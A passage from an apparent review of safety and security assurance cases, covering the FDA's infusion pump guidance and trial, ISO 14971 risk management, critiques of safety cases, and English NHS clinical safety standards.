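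Anyone can read Wheeler's case and compare it with the code. Publishing it is also less risky than it would be for a carmaker, because attackers can already study the program. But nobody outside the project has to approve a case before the badge appears, and the public may never check it. Wheeler, who had helped to create the scheme, showed that a capable author can write a useful case for a modest web application, but his example does not show how good the average silver-badge case is.

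For medical devices, the review describes a 2014 template by Anita Finnegan and Fergal McCaffery with a separate argument for each security capability of a networked device. A group of security experts assessed their work. The International Electrotechnical Commission took up this approach in IEC/TR 80001-2-9 (2017), a technical report on using security assurance cases for medical devices connected to hospital networks. Manufacturers do not have to follow the advice in a technical report.

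### Security and the six questions

| Question | Cars | Silver badge |
|---|---|---|
| What do the authors claim? | A named system or component is secure, by the maker's definition | The project meets its own security requirements |
| How do they find the hazards? | Threat analysis, plus the threats listed in Regulation 155 | Threat model, trust boundaries and lists of common weaknesses |
| What counts as safe enough? | The maker's judgement of risk; the law requires "proportionate" protections | The project's own judgement |
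| Who can reject the case? | An assessor, possibly in-house; the authority can reject the vehicle | Nobody outside the project has to approve it |
| How do the owners keep it current? | Monitoring, yearly reports and renewal of the certificate every three years | The maintainers revise it when they choose |
| What shows that it made anything safer? | Interviews, worked examples and a small evaluation | A worked example |

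The biggest loss is the regulator who reads the argument and can reject it. Car authorities can refuse approval, but they base that decision on the risk assessment, the protections and the tests. An in-house assessor may be the last person to review the argument that connects them. Security also has no settled equivalent of ALARP, and carmakers and open-source projects still mostly decide for themselves how much risk to accept.

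Security engineers added some practices that nuclear operators could learn from. CASCADE requires authors to state explicitly that their lists are complete, and Wheeler showed that a full security case can be published. Carmakers must also keep watching for new attacks on vehicles they stopped making years ago.

No study described here compares products that have a security case with similar products that lack one. Such a comparison would be difficult for cars, because ISO/SAE 21434 and Regulation 155 arrived within months of each other and changed much more than documentation. Grimm (2026), in a dissertation at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, credits the two with establishing security engineering in vehicle development. This is a real change, but it does not depend on the cybersecurity case. Incident records would be the natural place to look for an effect, but *Gap analysis of ISO/SAE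 21434* (2023) found that the industry was concentrating on threat analysis early in development and paying less attention to handling vulnerabilities and incidents.

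## The FDA asks for assurance cases for infusion pumps, 2010 to 2026

In 2010, while security engineers were still trying out assurance cases in small studies, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asked the infusion pump industry to write them. Infusion pumps deliver medicines, nutrients and other fluids into a patient's body at a controlled rate. The FDA could keep a pump off the market, whereas CESG had only been able to advise its vendors.

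### The trouble with pumps

A nurse or other trained user programs the pump with a rate and a duration, and the pump can then deliver very small amounts of a powerful drug for hours. The FDA's *White Paper* (2010) credits pumps with reducing medication errors and cites an estimate that American hospitals and other healthcare settings had more than two million of them in 2006.

From 2005 through 2009, the FDA received about 56,000 reports of adverse events associated with infusion pumps, and firms carried out 87 recalls. Fourteen were Class I recalls, the most serious kind, in which there is a reasonable probability that the product will cause serious harm or death. Another 70 were Class II, in which any harm is likely to be reversible or the chance of serious harm is remote. The FDA said in a press release that the reports included more than 500 deaths. A report means that someone suspected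 the pump might have contributed to the death, not that the pump was shown to have caused it.

Some of the faults were simple. A software fault called "key bounce" made one pump occasionally register a single keystroke as two, such as "00" for "0". Other pumps did not make clear whether to enter a patient's weight in pounds or kilograms. Alarms failed to sound when there was a problem or gave false warnings, and some pumps sparked or caught fire.

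The Institute of Medicine's *Public Health Effectiveness of the FDA 510(k) Clearance Process* (2011) describes a case in which a pump displayed the words "buffer overflow" and shut down, and the patient died. Goodenough and colleagues had used the same flaw to illustrate a security case, but no attacker was involved here. The manufacturer eventually reproduced the fault and traced it to a small coding error in a software upgrade.

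The FDA had mostly dealt with such faults one at a time, and the same problems kept recurring in pumps from different manufacturers. It concluded that many came from poor design and engineering, but its usual methods of review did not reveal much about software. The FDA's *Infusion Pump Software Safety Research* explains that the agency had concentrated on how manufacturers developed software and on tests of the finished system. Checking the development process shows only indirectly how good the finished software is, and nobody knows how to comprehensively test all but the simplest systems. An assurance case would let reviewers ask why the manufacturer believed that a particular pump was safe.

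### The draft and the trial

On 23 April 2010, the FDA published draft guidance and wrote to the manufacturers, offering to have its own experts check their software for errors. The draft listed 56 potential hazards and asked manufacturers to submit an assurance case with each new pump. The FDA later settled on "safety assurance case" as its term for a safety case.

Manufacturers would submit these cases through the 510(k) process, which many medical devices go through to reach the American market. The manufacturer shows that its device is as safe and effective as one already legally sold, called the predicate. RAPS's *Tired of Problems with Infusion Pumps*, an article from a society of regulatory professionals, calls the request for a safety case "somewhat unusual" in this setting. A safety case usually makes an argument about one system rather than the comparison normally found in a 510(k)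 submission.

In August 2010, the trade newsletter The Gray Sheet reported that, according to the FDA, makers' early assurance cases had not been particularly successful (*Early Infusion Pump "Assurance" Cases Inadequate, CDRH Branch Chief Says*; CDRH is the FDA's centre for medical devices). The same month, FDAnews reported in *Draft Infusion Pump Guidance Needs Work, Devicemakers Say* (2010) that makers were questioning parts of the FDA's draft guidance and asking for more time. Neither complaint is surprising, since the makers had little experience of writing such cases and the FDA had little experience of explaining what it wanted.

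The Gray Sheet's *FDA, Industry Discuss Regulatory Impacts Of Infusion Pump Safety Steps* summarises a more serious objection from industry speakers at an FDA workshop, that stricter review might reduce recalls but could also delay safer designs. A hospital waiting for a better pump keeps using the old one. Richard Chapman, who headed the FDA branch that reviewed pumps, confirmed part of this, saying that preparing the cases was slowing submissions, according to The Gray Sheet's *Assurance Cases Are Slowing Down Infusion Pump Submissions, Branch Chief Says*.

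The FDA's trial of assurance cases covered 30 infusion pump submissions between April 2010 and August 2012. The agency's *Infusion Pump Improvement Initiative* reports that the cases led to more clearances and fewer withdrawn submissions. Makers took longer to answer the FDA's questions, but the FDA's review time did not change significantly.

These results are encouraging but hard to interpret. The FDA did not give figures for them or explain what it had compared the 30 submissions with. More clearances could mean that makers had designed better pumps, had explained them better, or had put off submitting weak ones. Clearance is also only the regulator's decision to let a pump be sold, and the trial did not track how the pumps performed in hospitals.

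### How long does a safety case take?

The FDA and the industry disagreed widely about how much work an assurance case takes. *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2014), a notice in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, records the dispute. The FDA first estimated 56 hours for each case, or one hour per hazard, then doubled the estimate to 112 hours after a maker objected. Another commenter thought that even an experienced team would need about 560 hours. A third informally surveyed manufacturers, whose answers averaged 12.83 person-months and went as high as 36. At 160 hours a month, the average is about 2,050 hours, or 18 times the FDA's revised estimate.

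The FDA did not accept the survey figure because the commenter had not explained how many hours made up a month. It also said that only the extra work of presenting the argument should count, since most of the effort goes into finding and controlling hazards, which the law already required of manufacturers.

This is a fair accounting rule, but if makers had already been doing the required analysis well, turning it into an argument should not have taken a year of someone's time. Either the survey answers included a lot of ordinary design work, as the FDA suspected, or some makers discovered while writing the case that they had not finished the analysis. If the second explanation is right, the case was expensive because writing it helped makers find and fill those gaps.

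The FDA's *Safety Assurance Case* (2014), its formal justification for collecting the information, put the cost at $7,280 per case. The agency based the hourly rate on the wages of marketing managers and lawyers. A case written mainly by those two professions would probably have several of the faults that Kelly warned about.

The FDA did not plan to hire more reviewers for the cases, and it did not expect the cases to lengthen reviews. That expectation may have been realistic, because a well-organised argument can help a reviewer find the important evidence quickly. But reviewers may also have had more to read without extra time to challenge it.

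### What the FDA asked for in 2014

On 2 December 2014 the FDA issued its final guidance, *Infusion Pumps Total Product Life Cycle*. The guidance defines a safety case in the usual terms of claim, argument and evidence. The FDA wants the case to show that the pump adequately addresses the hazards of its intended use in its intended environment. The claim has to cover who will use the pump and in what conditions, so a pump for patients at home needs a different argument from one for trained nurses.

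The final guidance groups the dangers into four system hazards:

- infusion delivery error, in which the patient gets the right drug but in the wrong amount, at the wrong time or in the wrong place
- incorrect therapy, in which the patient gets the wrong substance
- biological or chemical contamination
- traumatic injury, such as a burn, an electric shock or an air bubble in the bloodstream.

Eight tables then list example causes, sorted by source: operational, environmental, electrical, hardware, software, mechanical, biological and chemical, and use. Key bounce is in the hardware table and a stuck key is in the mechanical one. The table on use includes a user who presses a key twice by accident. A maker might deal with these three causes as follows (the controls and tests are invented for illustration):

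- Claim: the pump adequately addresses the hazard of infusion delivery error when trained nurses use it on a hospital ward.
- Sub-claim: a nurse will not start an infusion at a rate she did not intend because of a keypad fault or a slip of the finger.
- Argument: the software ignores a second signal that arrives too soon after the first, a test at start-up detects stuck keys, and the nurse must confirm the full rate on a separate screen.
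- Evidence: laboratory tests of worn keypads, and a study in which nurses program the pump under realistic interruptions.

The FDA recommends a traceability analysis to show that every hazardous situation the maker has identified has at least one control, and that the maker has tested every control in the final design. For the keypad, a table with one row for each cause would be enough. A reviewer can quickly spot a missing entry, but a listed control may still be weak. For example, a nurse who sees the confirmation screen forty times a day may soon press "yes" without reading it. The FDA lists users who ignore frequent warnings among its example hazards.

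Makers must also consider whether their controls could cause harm. An alarm that sounds too late, or a safety mechanism that stops the flow of a vital drug, can create a new hazardous situation. On this point the FDA cites a book by Nancy Leveson, who has criticized safety cases but has evidently influenced how people write them.

The FDA describes the tables as examples and tells makers to look for further causes in complaints, recall databases and reports on similar pumps. It also recommends a separate argument, called a confidence case, that the hazard analysis is complete and accurate. Hawkins describes a broader confidence argument that also covers whether the evidence is good enough, which the FDA places in the main argument.

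Chapman (2015) gives examples of the expected evidence in slides from May of that year, *The Role of Evidence in the Review of Infusion Pumps*. Chapman picks out a passage about "off-by-one" errors, in which a program miscounts its place in a list by one. A maker that has found such an error should provide evidence that it checked all the lists and that the faulty code did not cause trouble in the parts of the software that used it. Fixing the error is not enough, because one mistake is treated as a sign that there may be others like it.

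The Gray Sheet's *Final Guidance* (2014) reported that the FDA's final text appeared to soften the earlier expectation that makers would always test pumps on patients. Makers may rely on simulated use if that is enough to support the argument. Otherwise, the FDA recommends a clinical investigation.

The FDA advises makers to start the safety case alongside the design and maintain it throughout the pump's life, as nuclear operators do. Its reviewers also compare the argument with reports about pumps already in use (postmarket data). If a maker argues that a certain connector cannot work loose, but hospitals keep reporting loose connectors on a similar pump, the reviewer has good reason to object. This outside check may be the most useful thing the FDA added to the method, and none of the security cases described earlier had one.

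### Safe, or as safe as the last one

A British nuclear operator has to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable, whereas the FDA clears a pump if it is "substantially equivalent" to its predicate, the existing device it is compared with. Most new pumps differ from the predicate in their technology, so their makers must show that the new pump is as safe and effective as the predicate and does not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness. In its 2014 justification, the FDA therefore describes the assurance case as an argument that the pump is "comparably safe".

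The comparison gives "safe enough" a more definite meaning than security engineers ever found for it. A maker can argue that its new pump handles each hazard at least as well as an existing one. It also makes sense to spend most of the effort on what has changed, such as a new touchscreen on a pump that has the same motor as the predicate.

But comparing a new pump with a predicate sets a low standard if the predicate is badly designed. The FDA began its initiative because pumps already on the market had too many design faults, and those same pumps could serve as predicates. Suppose the old pump has a confusing screen that the maker could fix cheaply in the new one. ALARP would require the fix, because it costs little and makes the pump safer. Under substantial equivalence, a new pump with the same screen might still pass, because it would be no worse than the predicate.

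Small increases in the failure rate can also add up. If every generation of pumps fails 5% more often than the one before, and tests cannot detect a difference that small, the tenth successor will fail about 63% more often than the original, even though every comparison looked satisfactory. These figures are hypothetical, and better technology may well lower failure rates, but comparing each pump only with its predecessor sets no fixed limit on how far the rate can rise.

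Comparing a pump with its predicate still takes a lot of evidence. Suppose the predicate delivers a wrong dose once in 10,000 infusions. A maker would need about 30,000 realistic infusions without an error to be reasonably confident that its pump was no worse, by the same arithmetic as for the valve in the security discussion. Most makers couldn't run such a test for every type of error before sale, so they have to compare how the two pumps prevent errors. An argument organised by hazard is a good way to do that.

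The FDA also expected safety cases to help when makers modify a pump. Makers tend to analyse a change's effects only on the part they changed, and a case for the whole pump would help them trace effects elsewhere. For example, a new battery might alter how long the alarm can sound. This requires the maker to have a case for the whole pump already, and the FDA asks for one when a maker modifies an older pump that lacks it.

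The definition in the FDA's final guidance requires the pump to address its hazards "adequately" and does not mention the predicate. So in practice, makers write an argument about their own pump, and the FDA uses it to decide how that pump compares with its predicate. A careful reviewer can use this difference to demand more than equality with the predicate. But if a maker's argument is weak and its pump is no worse than the predicate, the maker could fairly ask which legal test it had failed.

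### What the FDA can insist on

The FDA originally planned to make its requests binding. In its 2010 white paper, it said it intended to turn the draft guidance into a "special control", a set of requirements for a particular type of device. Makers of new and existing pumps would then have had to follow the recommendations or do something reasonably equivalent. The Federal Register notice of December 2014 still refers to the 2010 text as a "special control draft guidance", but the final version is not binding. Makers may use another approach that satisfies the law, and the FDA does not prescribe a format for safety cases.

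A maker can therefore decline to write an assurance case without breaking the law. But it would still have to convince the same reviewers who have said how they would like to see the information that its pump was substantially equivalent, which gives the request considerable weight. The Gray Sheet reported that Republican senators were concerned about the FDA using draft guidance to set policy.

The law gives the FDA more power over factories. The agency can inspect a maker before clearing a pump, and can withhold clearance if the maker has broken the rules on quality systems in a way that is likely to present a serious risk. It began a round of inspections in November 2011 and visited all 20 registered manufacturers. It reports that the findings improved. These inspections may have made pumps safer, which makes it harder to tell what the safety cases contributed.

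Even with these limits, the arrangement is closer to British nuclear practice than anything in the car industry's security rules is. Outside experts read the argument itself before the product is sold, and they can refuse clearance if the submission does not show equivalence.

### Guidance that stayed with pumps

In January 2011 the FDA announced that it would evaluate assurance cases as part of a plan to strengthen the 510(k) programme, with infusion pumps as the first test. The guidance that followed covers eight product codes, all for pumps, their accessories or their software. It excludes pumps in Class III systems, the highest-risk category, which go through a different approval process. The FDA suggests that makers of those pumps may still find parts of the guidance useful.

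In August 2017 the FDA stopped seeking separate approval for the paperwork for safety cases. The FDA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2017) explains that the agency's paperwork estimate for 510(k) submissions already included this work, and confirms that the pump guidance still represented the agency's thinking. A cover note later directed makers to June 2023 guidance on software documentation, under which infusion pumps should generally meet the more demanding of its documentation levels. In 2026 the FDA's website still listed the pump guidance as final, with the same statement that it is not legally enforceable.

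### Recalls since 2014

Firms have continued to recall pumps. The FDA's *TPLC*, a database of records on each type of device, lists 90 recalls of general infusion pumps between early 2021 and March 2026. Of these, 46 were Class I, the most serious class, 43 were Class II and one was Class III.

Comparing these 90 recalls with the 87 from 2005 through 2009 does not show whether safety cases made a difference, because the two figures cover different sets of pumps. The earlier one includes insulin pumps, feeding pumps and other special types, while the later one covers a single product code. Some of the later recalls also have little to do with a manufacturer's design. For example, one of the recalling firms, Infusion Pump Repair, appears from its name to repair pumps rather than design them.

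Many recalled pumps are also old. The FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Medfusion Model 3010 Syringe Pump* (2024) concerns a pump whose 510(k) number dates from 2004, six years before the draft guidance. The FDA's *Smiths Medical ASD Inc. Recalls Medfusion Model 4000 Syringe Pump* covers 50,743 pumps, distributed between November 2010 and July 2023, with faults in earlier versions of their software. An outsider can't learn anything about safety cases from a recall like this without knowing whether the maker submitted one, and for which version of the software.

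Adverse event reports are an even less reliable measure. For general pumps, the FDA received 199,342 reports in 2021, 888,020 in 2022 and 53,488 in 2025. The safety of the pumps cannot have changed that much in so few years. More than half of the reports since 2021 list "crack" as a problem, and about half of all reports record no clinical signs or symptoms in a patient. Changes in how firms report damaged parts could easily hide any change in the number of injured patients.

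An industry website has published a longer count based on the FDA's records, *FDA Infusion Pump Recalls* (Chen, 2026). It shows 11 Class I pump recalls in 2014, 27 in 2020 and 27 in 2025. The count includes implanted pumps, which the guidance does not cover, and Chen could find a classification for only about half of the 1,180 recall records. Older records are among those without a classification, so part of the rise may come from better record-keeping.

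Chen found that the most common causes were software and alarm faults, and described a 2025 recall in which Baxter pumps had software meant for a different version of the same pump. The FDA had listed "incorrect version installed" as a possible cause of harm in 2014, so a fault can reach hospitals even after the regulator has told makers to look for it. The recall does not show whether anyone had written a safety case for those pumps or, if so, what it said about software versions.

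Published research has not filled the gap. *A Hazard Analysis of Class I Recalls of Infusion Pumps* (Gao, Wen and colleagues, 2019) sorted 70 recalls from 2001 to 2017 by hazard and direct cause. It found that inaccurate dosage was an important source of risk and component failure was the main direct cause. The results could help a pump maker check its list of hazards, but the study did not examine whether safety cases prevented such failures.

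Outsiders would struggle to do that study because safety cases, like much of a 510(k) submission, are confidential. The FDA said in 2014 that it did not intend to publish or tabulate the results. Researchers would need to link each pump model to its 510(k) submission, its clearance date, and whether the maker supplied a safety case. They would also need the number of pumps in use and the number of infusions to calculate rates of serious harm over the same length of time after each model's clearance. Even then, they would have to separate the effect of the safety cases from that of the inspections and other changes that began at about the same time.

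The FDA could do a simpler study with files it already has. For each recalled pump with a safety case, its staff could check how the argument dealt with the fault that led to the recall. They might find that the maker had missed the hazard, chosen a control that did not work, or relied on bad evidence. They might also find that the argument was sound but the factory had not built the pump as described. A few dozen such comparisons would show reviewers where the arguments usually fail, though not how many lives safety cases had saved.

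## Medical device makers combine assurance cases with ISO 14971, 2011 to 2026

Pump makers already had a method for finding and controlling hazards when the FDA asked them for assurance cases. Medical device makers generally follow ISO 14971, an international standard for managing a device's risks. *Medical devices* (2019), the American edition published by the Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation, requires a maker to identify hazards, estimate and evaluate the risks, control them, and monitor whether the controls work. Much of this also goes into an assurance case, so a maker could reasonably ask why it needs both.

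### The ISO 14971 process

The standard separates three ideas that people often run together. A hazard might be a bag of morphine hanging above a patient. A hazardous situation is one that exposes someone to the hazard, such as an open tube between the bag and the patient's vein. Harm is the injury that may follow, in this case an overdose. The maker then works through these steps:

1. Plan the work, and decide in advance which risks would be acceptable.
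2. Describe how people will use the device and how they might misuse it. List the hazards, and trace the events that could turn each one into a hazardous situation.
3. Estimate each risk from the severity of the harm and its probability. Engineers often multiply the probability of the hazardous situation by the probability that it leads to harm. If nobody can estimate a probability, as often happens with software faults, the maker lists the possible consequences and works from those.
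4. Compare each risk with the criteria in the plan.
5. Control the risks that are too high. The maker should prefer a safer design to a protective measure such as an alarm, and either of those to a warning in the manual. It must check that each control works and does not create new hazards.
6. Evaluate the remaining risk. If it is still too high and no further control is practicable, the maker may weigh it against the medical benefit.
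7. Judge all the remaining risks together, and keep collecting information after the device goes on sale.

Step 6 suits medicine well because doctors may accept a risk in a chemotherapy pump that nobody would accept in a vitamin pump. But the standard does not specify how much risk is acceptable, so the maker sets its own criteria, subject to the law.

The maker keeps the results in a risk management file, which can be in any format and may refer to documents stored elsewhere. A reader must be able to trace each hazard to its analysis, its evaluation, the controls, the evidence that the controls work, and the judgment on the remaining risk.

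### One hazard, recorded twice

The FDA lists "uncontrolled flow" among its example hazards for infusion pumps. One possible cause is a pump placed much higher than the point where the tube enters the patient. A one-metre column of fluid produces a pressure of about 74 millimetres of mercury, several times the usual pressure in an arm vein. Many pumps hold the fluid back by pinching the tube. If a nurse opens the pump door to change the tubing, the tube can spring open and let the drug run in by gravity.

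A line in the risk management file might contain the following (the design and the numbers are invented for illustration):

- Hazardous situation: the pump is a metre above the patient, a nurse opens the door without first closing the hand clamp on the tube, and a strong painkiller flows freely.
- Harm: an overdose that stops the patient's breathing.
- Risk before control: the situation arises once in 10,000 infusions and causes serious harm one time in 20, so the probability of harm is one in 200,000. The maker's criteria rate this as unacceptable.
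- Control: a spring clamp closes the tube automatically when the door opens.
- Verification: a test report shows that the clamp fails no more than once in 1,000 openings.
- Remaining risk: one in 200 million, which is acceptable.

The same hazard might become this branch of an assurance case:

- Claim: gravity will not deliver a harmful dose when trained nurses use the pump on a hospital ward, at any height the manual allows, with the tubing sets it lists.
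- Sub-claims: the mechanism holds the tube shut while the door is closed; the spring clamp shuts before the mechanism releases the tube; and the clamp still works after years of use and cleaning.
- Argument: fluid has to pass either the mechanism or the clamp to reach the patient, and at least one of them is always shut.
- Evidence: flow tests at the greatest permitted height, tests of worn clamps, and a study in which hurried nurses change the tubing.
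- Confidence argument: the engineers searched complaints and recalls of similar pumps for other ways that gravity could cause a free flow, and dealt with the ones they found.

The hazard, the clamp and the test report appear in both. The FDA's traceability analysis also repeats work that the file already requires.

The assurance case adds the reasons for believing the numbers. The file's figure of one in 200 million assumes that clamp failures are independent of the events that leave the tube open. That may be wrong, because a nurse too rushed to close the hand clamp may also fit the tubing badly, so that the spring clamp cannot shut. If this happened one time in ten when the tube was left open, the risk would be about one in two million, or 100 times the file's figure. The assurance case also states an assumption about which tubing hospitals will use, so a reviewer can question it.

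A careful engineer could write all of this in the risk management file, as the standard allows. But a table of hazards has no obvious place for it, and a row can look complete without it.

Before the FDA published its draft guidance, Weinstock and Goodenough (2009) made a similar point in *Towards an Assurance Case Practice for Medical Devices*. They described an imaginary pump that had to sound an alarm between 10 and 15 minutes before its battery ran out. A maker could show that the pump met this requirement by testing it with old and new batteries. Those tests would not show that 10 minutes is long enough for someone to respond, or that anyone would hear the alarm. Weinstock and Goodenough suggested organising the argument around the hazard, so that a reviewer can judge the requirement as well as the test.

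### Guidance on using both

The FDA encourages makers to reuse their risk management work "to avoid duplication", so a maker can use the same hazard analysis and test reports in its assurance case and its ISO 14971 risk management file.

AAMI published more detailed advice as TIR38. The first version, *Medical Device Safety Assurance Case Report Guidance* (2015), has chapters on hazards, the confidence case and common mistakes. Its annexes cover substantial equivalence and a pump template from AdvaMed, the device makers' trade association. AAMI replaced it with the 51-page *Medical device safety assurance case guidance* (2019), which includes a detailed hypothetical example.

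The 2019 guidance covers all medical devices in its title, but its stated purpose is to help makers comply with "new additional FDA pre-market requirements for infusion pumps". The industry's standards body thus describes the FDA's nonbinding requests as requirements, which suggests that few makers would feel free to ignore them.

Nobody has reliably measured how much work makers duplicate, and the FDA and the industry disagreed widely about how long an assurance case takes. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018), based on interviews with nine practitioners, some from the medical device industry, lists poor guidance on building arguments among the common criticisms of assurance cases. Without good guidance, a maker is likely to spend more time on the argument, which it cannot copy from its risk management file.

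Makers can avoid duplication by sharing evidence between the risk management file and the assurance case, but it would be better to write the argument by hand, at least for the most dangerous hazards. Automatically turning every row of the file into a claim would take the least effort, but the resulting diagram would look impressive without adding any reasoning to the file. Habli and colleagues also suggest that safety cases may work partly by making engineers understand their system better, and that automation could remove this benefit.

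### Does arguing for safety make people see it?

Nancy Leveson, an engineering professor at MIT, advised the US presidential commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill. After the spill, many people proposed safety cases as a remedy. Leveson studied the method and argued against it in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). In 2014 she summarised her reasons on a safety engineers' mailing list, in a thread called *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*.

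Leveson's main objection concerns confirmation bias, the tendency to notice and believe evidence for what one already thinks. An engineer who has to argue that a pump is safe will look for tests that support the claim. She thought reviewers have the same bias, and most of the published safety cases she had seen were, in her view, incorrect. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) reports that researchers had found it extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce a safety case free of this bias.

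Hazard analysis under ISO 14971 requires engineers to imagine how the device could hurt someone. A maker that does this thoroughly before writing the argument has some protection against looking only for evidence that the device is safe. Hawkins similarly replies to Leveson that a good safety case also examines why the system may be unsafe.

Wilkinson accepts that the bias is real and says this is why British and Australian offshore regulators emphasise rigorous challenge. He criticises Leveson for paying too little attention to the regulator's role. Wilkinson had worked on the British offshore regime and was the main designer of Australia's regulator, so he knew these systems well but also had reason to defend them. Peter Ladkin, writing on the same mailing list as Leveson, said in *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias* that he saw no systematic bias among the assessors he knew. He said some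 companies presented the same cases for the same equipment to both civil aviation authorities and safety-case regulators.

Neither man's experience settles the matter, because people rarely notice their own bias or that of colleagues they respect. In Leveson's thread, Andrew Rae of the University of York proposed a better approach, which was to test whether an explicit argument helps reviewers find weaknesses and whether telling them that a system is probably safe makes them miss more. Such experiments would cost much less than a study of accidents. A researcher could plant errors in a pump's documents, give some reviewers the risk management file alone and others the file with an assurance case, and count the errors each group found.

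### Too many different arguments

In *The Recent Trend to Assurance Cases* (2010), Tom Maibaum, Alan Wassyng and colleagues at McMaster University in Canada warned that if every software maker invents its own argument, regulators will face "hundreds of one off safety cases" and have little chance to build up expertise. They contrasted this with ordinary engineering, which has detailed rules for particular products. For instance, a Canadian standard for thin concrete shells sets a minimum strength for the concrete after 28 days, which an inspector can measure. The McMaster group liked safety cases as a way to organise an argument, but wanted much stricter rules about the evidence and the methods of analysis.

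Leveson raised the same problem, using figures from offshore oil. Norway had about 100 staff checking 105 installations, and Britain had roughly as many inspectors as rigs. The United States had about 60 inspectors for 3,500 installations, or one for every 58. She doubted that American agencies could ever hire enough people to examine safety cases properly. She also said some American companies promoting safety cases hoped to avoid the hazard analysis that existing rules required.

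The usual reply is that detailed rules cannot keep up with new technology. Wilkinson adds that North Sea platforms differ too much for one set of rules. He also argues that a rulebook, too, rests on an unproved claim that anyone who follows it will be safe. Maibaum and colleagues found such arguments unconvincing, because engineers update their codes regularly and accept some loss of creativity in exchange for safety.

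Infusion pumps suit the critics' proposal better than oil platforms do, because makers have sold them for decades and most pumps do a similar job. The FDA adopted part of the proposal by specifying four system hazards, listing example causes and recommending technical standards for electrical safety. It also encourages makers to reuse earlier argument structures where they fit. A reviewer who has read several pump cases should therefore know what to expect in the next one. But the FDA lets makers choose the format, and it gives no general rule for when an argument is good enough.

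Maibaum and colleagues also pointed out that American medical devices must be effective as well as safe, and that safety cases were not designed to handle tension between these goals. A pump that stops whenever it detects a tiny air bubble protects the patient from the bubble but may interrupt a drug that keeps the patient's heart beating. ISO 14971 helps because the maker has to check whether a control creates new risks, and may weigh a remaining risk against the medical benefit. An assurance case that left out this reasoning would be less useful than the ISO 14971 risk management file.

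### Studies of whether assurance cases work

Leveson's last objection was that supporters had not shown that safety cases reduce accidents. She noted that civil aviation relies on prescriptive rules and has one of the best safety records of any industry. The comparison is suggestive, but aviation also has well-trained operators and investigates its accidents thoroughly, so its record does not show which kind of regulation works better.

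Wilkinson relies on the consultancy Vectra's 2003 review of the literature on Britain's safety case rules. Vectra found good support for the view that the rules improved how companies identified and controlled hazards. Some companies examined their operations in a structured way for the first time when they wrote a safety case. Evidence about safety culture was mixed, and some companies questioned whether the benefits justified the cost. These findings support using safety cases where there was little systematic analysis before. A device maker that already follows ISO 14971 carefully should expect a smaller gain.

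NASA paid for two studies of assurance cases in general. Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill (2015) described twelve examples from a range of fields and reviewed ways of evaluating cases. They then reviewed the literature and interviewed practitioners for *Understanding What It Means for Assurance Cases to "Work"* (2017). They identified seven claims that people make for the method, including that assurance cases are more comprehensive than conventional methods alone, organise information better and offer an efficient route to certification.

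Habli and colleagues call the second study a valuable step, but note that it relied entirely on published work and on what practitioners said about themselves. Little of that published work was systematic research. Although Habli and colleagues are safety case researchers themselves, they judge the evidence for the method's value to be weak.

The alternatives to assurance cases have not been tested much more thoroughly. Graydon and Holloway, in *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, observe that aviation software has a good safety record but that little is known about whether the standards for safety-critical software work. So the lack of evidence does not favour a risk management file over an assurance case, but it does matter when a regulator asks for both, because the maker could have spent the money for the second document on more testing.

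Habli and colleagues outline a study of almost exactly this choice. It would compare a safety case for aircraft software with a detailed hazard log and with the documents that an aviation software standard requires. Researchers would first examine how well engineers understood and controlled the hazards with each, then spend five years counting safety incidents caused by software. Habli and colleagues suggest that a clearer argument might make little difference to a conventional wheel-braking system but might reduce incidents in an aircraft that taxis by itself.

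If that is right, an assurance case would help most with unfamiliar devices, such as a pump whose software recommends doses, and least with slightly modified versions of old ones. The FDA already allows for this by recommending in its guidance that the argument be in proportion to the pump's risk, its complexity and how well people understand its hazards. But the FDA chose infusion pumps because of their poor record, not their novelty. A maker that keeps repeating a known mistake may need a better test or a firmer rule more than a new argument.

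### Clinical safety cases in England

England's National Health Service (NHS) also requires safety cases for health software, such as electronic patient records and prescribing systems. Two national standards set the requirements: DCB0129 for the manufacturer, and DCB0160 for the hospital or other organisation that puts the software into use. Each organisation must keep a hazard log and a risk management file, and write a clinical safety case report that sets out the argument and evidence. A clinical safety officer, who must be a registered clinician with suitable training, approves the work.

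Requiring a report from the hospital as well fills a gap in the American system. The FDA lists "incorrect drug library loaded" as a possible cause of harm from a pump. The drug library contains the dose limits for each medicine, which hospitals often set themselves. An American pump maker can argue that its software makes such errors unlikely, but it cannot check every hospital's entries. In England, a hospital that installs a prescribing system must examine how its own settings and working practices could harm patients.

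The English standards are weaker on independent assessment. The clinical safety officer normally works for the organisation that writes the report, and the standards do not require a regulator to approve the report before the software goes into use. A hospital can refuse to buy a product with a poor report if its staff have the time and skill to read it. A study by Mark Sujan and others for the Health Foundation, a British charity, examined the use of safety cases in healthcare. Habli and colleagues cite it among the works that drew attention to the lack of empirical evaluation.

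### Medical devices and the six questions

| Question | US infusion pumps | English health software |
|---|---|---|
| What do the authors claim? | The pump adequately addresses its hazards for stated users and conditions | The software is safe enough for its clinical use; the hospital argues this for its own setting |
| How do they find the hazards? | Hazard analysis, the FDA's example tables, complaints and recalls | Hazard analysis by the manufacturer and again by the hospital |
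| What counts as safe enough? | The maker's own risk criteria, then substantial equivalence to an existing pump | Risk criteria that each organisation sets for itself |
| Who can reject the case? | FDA reviewers, who can refuse clearance | A clinical safety officer, usually in-house; a hospital can also decline to buy |
| How do the owners keep it current? | The maker updates it, and most changes to a pump need a new 510(k) | Both organisations revise their reports when the software or its use changes |
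| What shows that it made anything safer? | An FDA trial that measured clearances, not harm to patients | No comparison of patient outcomes |

The rule on changes gives the FDA more control over pumps than security regulators have over most software. The agency expects most modifications to affect safety or effectiveness enough to require a new submission, so its reviewers should see the revised argument before the modified pump goes on sale.

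## Voluntary safety self-assessments for self-driving cars in the United States, 2016 to 2026

Carmakers can sell a new car in the United States without federal approval, whereas the maker of a new infusion pump usually needs the FDA's clearance first. Under a 1966 law, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets minimum standards for features such as brakes, lights and crash protection, and each manufacturer certifies that its own vehicles meet them. NHTSA can test vehicles already on the market and order a recall if it finds a safety defect. The states license drivers and set the rules for using the roads.

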